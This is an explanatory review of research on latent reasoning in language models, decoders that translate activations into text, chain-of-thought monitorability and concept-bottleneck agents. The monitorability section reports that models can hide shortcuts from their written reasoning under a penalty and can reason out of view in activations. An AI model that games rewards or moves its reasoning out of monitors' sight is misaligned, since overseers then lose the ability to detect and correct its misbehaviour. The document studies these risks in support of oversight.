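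The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Aswal and colleagues show that the latent steps matter for arithmetic in Coconut and CODI, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe show that the expected numbers are usually present in those steps. It remains uncertain whether the models use those numbers. In the crossword example, a researcher could change the vector to represent 50 instead of 30. If the final answer then changed from 70 to 90, that would be strong evidence that the model adds the number people can read in the vector.

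Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, argue more confidently that latent vectors are compressed and faithful versions of written steps. Part of their evidence comes from interventions on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Small changes to an early vector, chosen to favour a particular answer, altered between 21.5 and 24.1 per cent of answers. This shows that the vectors can influence the answer, but a change that alters the answer need not correspond to any step a person would recognise.

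Chang and colleagues' other results suggest that the latent vectors only weakly influence the model's answers. Removing all the vectors changed only 10.7 per cent of answers. Transplanting them from one question into another changed 2.5 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for transplanting a written chain. Chang and colleagues interpret the transplants as a transfer of reasoning plans because the vectors shifted some probabilities towards the answer to the question they came from. But the transplants almost never changed the final answer, so any such plans are at best a small part of the model's reasoning.

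### Turning activations into text

Another approach is to give the model a built-in decoder that turns its vectors into text. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) lists "explainable" among five requirements for a good latent thought. Its system, FLaRe, first trains one network to compress a written solution into eight vectors and another, the decoder, to turn the vectors back into text. The reasoning model then learns to produce such vectors from a question, starting from random noise and refining it in 20 steps. The model answers from these vectors, and researchers can use the decoder to read them as text.

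In a final stage, FLaRe is trained on questions that come with answers but no worked solutions, and learns from those of its own thoughts that the translator turns into a correct answer. This is closer to learning from reward than the training of Coconut or CODI. Because it favours thoughts that the translator can decode, it also encourages the model to stay translatable, which RLVR does not.

The translation can still mislead. In one version of FLaRe, the translated text reached the right answer on 61.3 per cent of questions, while the model was right on only 50.7 per cent from the same vectors. On at least one question in ten, a person would have read a correct solution although the model gave a wrong answer. Ouali and colleagues explain that the translator writes word by word and can turn a slightly faulty vector into a well-formed solution. This is a serious problem if the purpose of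 the translation is to find the model's mistakes.

Researchers also want to translate the activations of models that were not designed for it. The Jacobian lens, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026, describes a model's activations using directions that each correspond to a word. Aswal and colleagues report that other researchers have since extended it to latent reasoning. They also cite a case in which the lens suggested that a model was following a certain strategy, but interventions on those directions did not support this. They conclude that a readable pattern can suggest what a model is computing, but only interventions can show whether the model uses that pattern.

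A further limitation of any translator that produces ordinary language is that it has to describe an agent's unfamiliar concepts in existing words. Its description of why AlphaZero retreated its queen might sound like a familiar chess idea, which could hide the difference that researchers most wanted to find. Checking whether the description predicts the effects of interventions would help, but somebody would first have to suspect that it was wrong.

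### The case for keeping reasoning readable

Given these limits, some researchers would rather keep the reasoning in words. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind argue for this in *The case for reasoning transparency*, an essay published by the DeepMind Institute, whose essays do not represent Google's official view. They argue that the chain of thought lets people watch for scheming and deception, and that developers must try to preserve this ability.

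Both had already joined researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and other organisations in signing *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which describes the opportunity to monitor models' reasoning as fragile. This matters because, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only its actions and outputs. Even an incomplete chain can be useful in this way. In Google's training run, the model mentioned most of its shortcuts before the penalty began to affect its reasoning.

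The issue became more urgent in September 2026. According to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", which runs a network's activations through some of its layers repeatedly. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers believe Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

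Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure of how many calculations a model can carry out in sequence without writing anything down. As a rough illustration, a network with 12 layers can perform 12 layers of calculation before it has to choose a word. With six latent steps, each of which feeds the result back to the start, it can perform about 84. A high count means that a model can do more reasoning without writing it down, but it does not mean that the model is hiding anything.

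*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* recommends that developers publish four indicators. They cover how natural the chains of thought are, how faithfully they reflect the model's reasoning, how well a monitor detects misbehaviour and how much the chains help the monitor detect it. In the paper's audit, none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four.

Keeping chains of thought readable through training is difficult. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers generally avoid training chains of thought to "look nice", and Google's experience supports this advice. But if developers put no pressure on the text, it can drift away from readable language during RLVR.

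The effect of penalizing a model's chain of thought probably depends on what is penalized. A penalty for mentioning shortcuts directly rewards the model for leaving them out, but a model can stop switching between English and Chinese without concealing anything. DeepSeek's penalty for switching languages made the chains more readable but lowered performance somewhat. The chains may also have become less informative, because a model could learn to write tidy English and do more of its work in its activations. To find out, developers would have to measure both readability and completeness before and after adding such a penalty.

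Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that advances in AI must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. Following that principle could mean giving up the benefits of latent reasoning. FLaRe reached 97 per cent of the accuracy of written reasoning in a quarter of the time, and CODI on Llama was also faster and slightly less accurate. In these small models, then, written reasoning is slower but no less accurate. A fourfold speedup is still a strong commercial reason to abandon it, and larger models trained by reinforcement learning might also become more accurate by reasoning in vectors.

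## Agents built to decide through human concepts

A chain of thought lets people read some of a model's reasoning, but the model can still act on things it never wrote down. A concept bottleneck is a design meant to prevent this. One network, the concept predictor, turns each observation into values for a list of named concepts, and the policy sees only those values. Koh and colleagues introduced the design for image classifiers in 2020, and other researchers have since adapted it to reinforcement learning. As a formula, the agent's action in a situation s is:

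a = π(g(s)), where g(s) = [c₁(s), c₂(s), …, cₖ(s)]

Here g is the concept predictor, each c is the value of one concept, and π is the policy.

Suppose a self-driving car has three concepts, "the light is red", "someone is on the crossing" and "the car ahead has stopped". Each has a value between 0 and 1, and the policy brakes the car if the values add up to more than 0.5. At one crossing the values are 0.05, 0.2 and 0.05, which total 0.3, so the car drives on. A passenger notices a child the camera has missed and changes the second value to 1. The total rises to 1.1, and the car brakes. Because the passenger understands what the concept means, they can correct the car without knowing anything about neural networks.

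### Choosing which concepts a decision needs

Somebody has to decide which concepts go on the list. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, automated this choice. They keep a concept if the agent would otherwise confuse situations that call for different actions. To compare two situations, they use:

D(s, s′) = the largest value of |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)| over all actions a

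Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows a good policy. D measures how much these values differ between two situations. Suppose driving on is worth 10 points at an empty crossing and −50 at an occupied one, while braking is worth 8 at both. Then D is 60, and the list should contain a concept that separates the two crossings. If two empty crossings differ only in the colour of a parked car, D is 0 and the list doesn't need a concept for the colour. The DRS algorithm picks a fixed number of concepts so that the pairs of situations they fail to separate have a low total D.

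People defined the candidate concepts by setting thresholds on quantities in each game, such as "ball velocity below −1". There were 12 candidates for balancing a pole on a cart, 44 for MiniGrid (where the agent fetches a key and opens a door) and 228 for Pong. When DRS kept a quarter of them and the concept values were perfect, its agents scored 159 per cent higher than those using the next-best selection method in the pole task and 28 per cent higher in MiniGrid, but did poorly in Pong. In MiniGrid, DRS consistently kept concepts about which way the agent was facing, which two simpler methods left out.

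These comparisons don't show how much the bottleneck lowers an agent's performance. Raman and colleagues compare their agents only with others that have bottlenecks, even though DRS needs estimates of Q from an ordinary agent. The scores allow a rough estimate, since 100 is the maximum in both the pole task and MiniGrid. An agent scored 93 in MiniGrid with concept values that were 95 per cent accurate, and one with three concepts scored 77 in the pole task.

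When a program computes the concepts from the state of the game, they match their names by definition. When a network predicted them from images, Raman and colleagues found that it was at least 95 per cent accurate, except for speeds in the pole task, where it was at least 85 per cent accurate. They also corrected a random half of the concepts during play, which raised the reward in the pole task by 7 per cent. Correcting three-quarters raised it by 30 per cent, so the policy was using the concepts in roughly the intended way.

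### Learning what "left of" means from reward

Thresholds work less well for relations between objects, because the useful meaning of a relation varies from game to game. In the Atari game Kangaroo, the player climbs ladders between platforms, so being left of a ladder matters only when the player is on the same platform. In Skiing, the player has to steer before reaching a flag. In *GRAIL*, Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026) trained agents to learn such meanings from reward.

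The agent follows rules such as "go right if the player is left of a ladder". For each relation, such as "left of", a small network takes the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects and returns a value between 0 and 1. Before training, a language model writes a short program as a rough template for each relation. Training rewards the agent for playing well and penalises it for departing from the template, and the penalty can shrink as training goes on.

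Shindo and colleagues first tested the agents in simplified games without enemies. The table gives average scores.

| Source of the concepts' meanings | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| No concepts (ordinary neural network) | 1,045 | 453 |
| Reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| Fixed templates from Claude | 910 | 559 |
| Reward and Claude's templates | 3,625 | 981 |
| Definitions written by experts | 3,683 | 983 |

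Agents using the learned concepts performed about as well as those using the experts' definitions and far better than the ordinary network. However, the ordinary network received only the screen, while the other agents also received exact object positions from the game's memory and rules that a language model had written. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of deciding through concepts.

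In the full games, Shindo and colleagues combined the rules with an ordinary neural policy that takes the screen as input, so the agent no longer decided only through concepts. In Kangaroo, the version with Claude's templates scored highest, at 8,155, but reached the top of the level only 0.79 times per game, compared with 3.48 for the version with the experts' definitions. In Seaquest, where the player rescues divers, the experts' version scored 4,706 without completing a rescue, while the version with GPT-4o's templates completed about one per game.

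To check each concept's meaning, the researchers mapped where it was active. In Kangaroo, "left of ladder" usually covered a band along the right platform. In Skiing, "left of flag" covered an area to the left of the flag and uphill of it. The maps also showed that some agents wrongly treated a ladder on another platform as relevant, and that "on ladder" was biased towards the top platform, probably because reaching the top gave such a large reward.

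A map is a good check for a concept with only two inputs, though the main examples came from the best training run and the researchers judged them by eye. The Skiing map also suggests how reward can change a concept. The rule ties "left of flag" to a steering action, so training favours whatever meaning makes that action earn more reward. The learned concept may be closer to "time to steer right" than to "left of". People can still understand it, but its name has become less accurate.

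### Concepts without labels

In *Escaping Local Views*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied teams of agents in StarCraft battles, where each agent controls one unit and sees only what is near it. Each agent's network has 16 slots for concepts, and its estimate of each action's value depends on their contents. Training encourages the slots to contain enough information to reconstruct the agent's observations, but no one specifies during training what any slot should represent.

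This is the only one of the three projects with a fairly direct comparison to unrestricted agents, and the agents with slots did better. On one of the hardest maps, with eight units against nine, they won more than 90 per cent of battles and kept improving after ordinary agents with the same method of combining their values had levelled off. But they also differed from the ordinary agents in receiving a bonus for exploring, without which they did badly on that map, and in being able to draw on a summary of their teammates' slots.

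Sun and colleagues named the slots after training. They measured how strongly each slot affected the reconstruction of each part of the observation, such as the details of one enemy, and then matched every part to a different slot. This gives each part a slot even if none fits it well. They named slot 2 "enemy unit 1 tracking" and slot 11 "self-state".

They then forced individual slots to "absent" or "present" for ten battles each. The unmodified team won all its battles. It won none with slot 11 forced to "absent" and one with slot 2 forced to "absent". It still won nine when the slot for the second teammate was forced either way. Slots 2 and 11 clearly matter, but these losses don't show that the slots represent what their names say, because disrupting any important slot might make a team lose. A better test of the "enemy unit 1" slot would be whether changing it altered how the agents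 treated that enemy and no other. The closest evidence comes from a single battle, in which slot 2 became less active as the enemy moved away, recovered when the enemy was near, and dropped sharply when the enemy died.

*Prism* (2026), which gives a Go-playing agent a bottleneck of numbered concepts, has the same limitation. Replacing the agent's moves with random ones whenever concept 16 was active cut its win rate against the program GNU Go from 100 to 51.8 per cent, which shows that the concept is important but not what it means.

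### How a concept's value can mislead

The designs above pass numbers to the policy instead of yes-or-no answers, and those numbers can carry information that the concept's name leaves out. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose the car's predictor gives "someone is on the crossing" a value of 0.02 for an empty crossing in daylight and 0.3 for an empty crossing at night, when it is less certain. Both values mean that probably nobody is there, but a flexible policy could learn to slow down at 0.3 because driving slowly at night earns more reward. The concept would then partly mean "it is dark", even though its name and accuracy had not changed.

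Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images that included no 4s or 5s. The correct answer was always no, so it gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. But a second network, given only the two predicted values, classified digits as odd or even correctly 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predicted values varied with how much each digit resembled a 4 or a 5, and this resemblance was related to whether the digit was odd.

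The researchers trained the first network before the second, so its training did not reward passing on the extra information. Training both together adds that reward. In another experiment, the task depended equally on three independent yes-or-no facts, but the model had concepts for only two. Mahinpei and colleagues measured how often the model ranked a random positive case above a random negative one. A network given the true values of the two facts scored 0.875, the best possible without the third. The model with two learned concepts scored 0.999, so it must have passed on information about the third fact through the values of those concepts.

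*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) turns this comparison into a measure:

leakage = accuracy with predicted concepts − best possible accuracy with true concepts

A negative result counts as zero. For the digits, leakage is 69 − 50 = 19 percentage points. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) instead measures how much the exact values reveal about the answer once the rounded values are known. Both measures can miss leakage when the model's other mistakes cancel the gain, or when the extra information is hard to measure.

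*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two further tests. The first shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, so a model that relies on them should do no better than chance. The second replaces the model's concept values with the true ones. If accuracy falls, the model was relying on other information in its own values. The paper's model passed both tests, while an earlier design with continuous values leaked a lot of this extra information.

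These tests come from image classification, but leakage is also possible in reinforcement learning agents. Raman and colleagues did not round their predicted concepts because they wanted to preserve information. The StarCraft agents leave much more room for leakage. Each has a memory of 64 numbers, which its network expands into 16 slots of 16 numbers, or 256 in total. The slots could therefore hold everything in the memory, so they are hardly a bottleneck. Even a slot forced to "absent" contains numbers that the network computes from the memory.

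Rounding every value to yes or no would remove most of the extra information, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that many rounded concepts together can still contain more information than expected. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) adds a training penalty for any information in a value beyond its own concept.

### A defence of leakage

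Removing leakage can make a model less accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so an accurate model needs some other source of information. In a test of identifying bird species from 22 concepts, a model without leakage was right 47.6 per cent of the time. A model with 500 additional unlabelled units was right 73.3 per cent of the time and predicted the 22 concepts almost as accurately as the model without leakage.

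The named concepts still mattered after the additional units were included. Espinosa Zarlenga had trained the model to answer well after someone corrected all its concepts, and its accuracy rose as people supplied more corrections. For each species, the five units with the largest weights were mostly the same as in the model without leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga calls this benign leakage and argues that a partial explanation from an accurate model is better than one from an inaccurate model.

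A passenger in a car would correct one concept rather than all of them, and a single correction can make the car drive worse. Suppose it is night, the crossing is empty and the passenger changes "someone is on the crossing" from 0.3 to 0. The correction is true, but the 0.3 was also the only sign of darkness, so the car speeds up. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, found that harmful corrections like this are common. They used Espinosa Zarlenga's training method on bird images with 50 concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. Correcting every concept helped on average, but in 91.2 per cent of the orders the model was at some point worse than with no corrections.

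Verghese and colleagues then added a penalty for any single correction that makes the model worse, which reduced the figure to 51.4 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy. The harm was usually small, and the penalty made it much smaller. However, these are averages over many images, so the mistake in a single case could still be large. Harm was also greater when the list of concepts left out more of what the task required, which is when Espinosa Zarlenga most recommends leakage.

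### When a vocabulary costs nothing

If the policy receives only true yes-or-no values, no extra information can leak through them, and any loss of performance comes from the vocabulary. The agent must act the same way in all situations with the same description, so the vocabulary causes no loss if each description has an action that is best in every situation it covers.

A policy that chooses the shared action for each description takes a best action in every situation, so it is perfect. If the situations under some description have no best action in common, whatever the policy chooses will be wrong in at least one of them, and an agent that reaches that situation will earn less reward than it could have. It isn't enough for each pair of situations to share a best action. If the best actions are left or right in one situation, right or straight on in another, and left or straight on in a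 third, every pair shares a best action but no action is best in all three.

Raman and colleagues give a small example that breaks the condition. Four squares numbered 1 to 4 form a ring, and at each step the agent can stay or move to a neighbouring square. It earns a point for each step it begins on square 1 or 3. A perfect agent stays on the odd squares and moves off the even ones. With a discount of 0.9, the odd squares are worth 10 points and the even ones 9, for an average of 9.5.

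The single concept "the number is even" is enough for this policy. With only the concept "the number is divisible by 3", squares 1, 2 and 4 have the same description, so the agent cannot stay on square 1 and leave the other two, as it should. Its best option is then to keep moving right until it reaches square 3, which lowers its average to about 9.1.

The loss can be much larger. Of two junctions with the same description, one might require a left turn and the other a right. If they are equally common, the car will turn the wrong way at these junctions half the time.

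Raman and colleagues also prove a limit on the loss:

loss ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest D between situations with the same description, and γ is the discount. For "the number is even", ε is 0, so the formula correctly gives no loss. For "divisible by 3", ε is 1.9 and the limit on the loss is 380 points, although no square is worth more than 10. So the formula is more useful for ranking vocabularies than for predicting the loss from using one.

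Like value equivalence, the condition depends on the task. If the car gets a new goal, such as saving fuel, two situations that used to have the same best action may now have different ones.

### Distinctions people have not drawn

An agent limited to a fixed set of human concepts can't follow the best policy whenever that policy depends on a difference that people have no concept for. In chess, for example, suppose an agent could see only the human concepts in Stockfish's formulas. A position where AlphaZero's queen retreat is best might then have the same description as one where the usual attack is best, and the agent would have to play one of them badly.

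None of these experiments directly measures this drop in performance. The bird model without leakage lost about 26 percentage points, but much of the missing information was in concepts that people had already named but the researchers had left off the list. *Prism* reports no measurable drop from its bottleneck in Go. But it also describes a win rate of 51.8 per cent as close to that of a random player, so its opponent was probably too weak to reveal one.

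Designers can always add concepts until the condition holds, but the resulting concepts may not explain the agent's decisions. A car whose only concept was an accurately named "braking is best" could still decide correctly whether to brake, but a passenger would learn nothing about why it braked. Concepts that agents learn from reward may become more like this, as "left of flag" seems to have done in Skiing.

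Mahinpei and colleagues suggest a more useful way to extend the list, which is to treat leakage as a sign that a concept is missing. If the car drives worse when a designer rounds its concept values, the designer can look for the extra information that the exact values carried. In the night-time example, the missing concept would be darkness, which is easy to name and add. In chess, it might be a pattern like those Schut and colleagues tried to teach grandmasters, which people would have to learn before they could check or correct its value.
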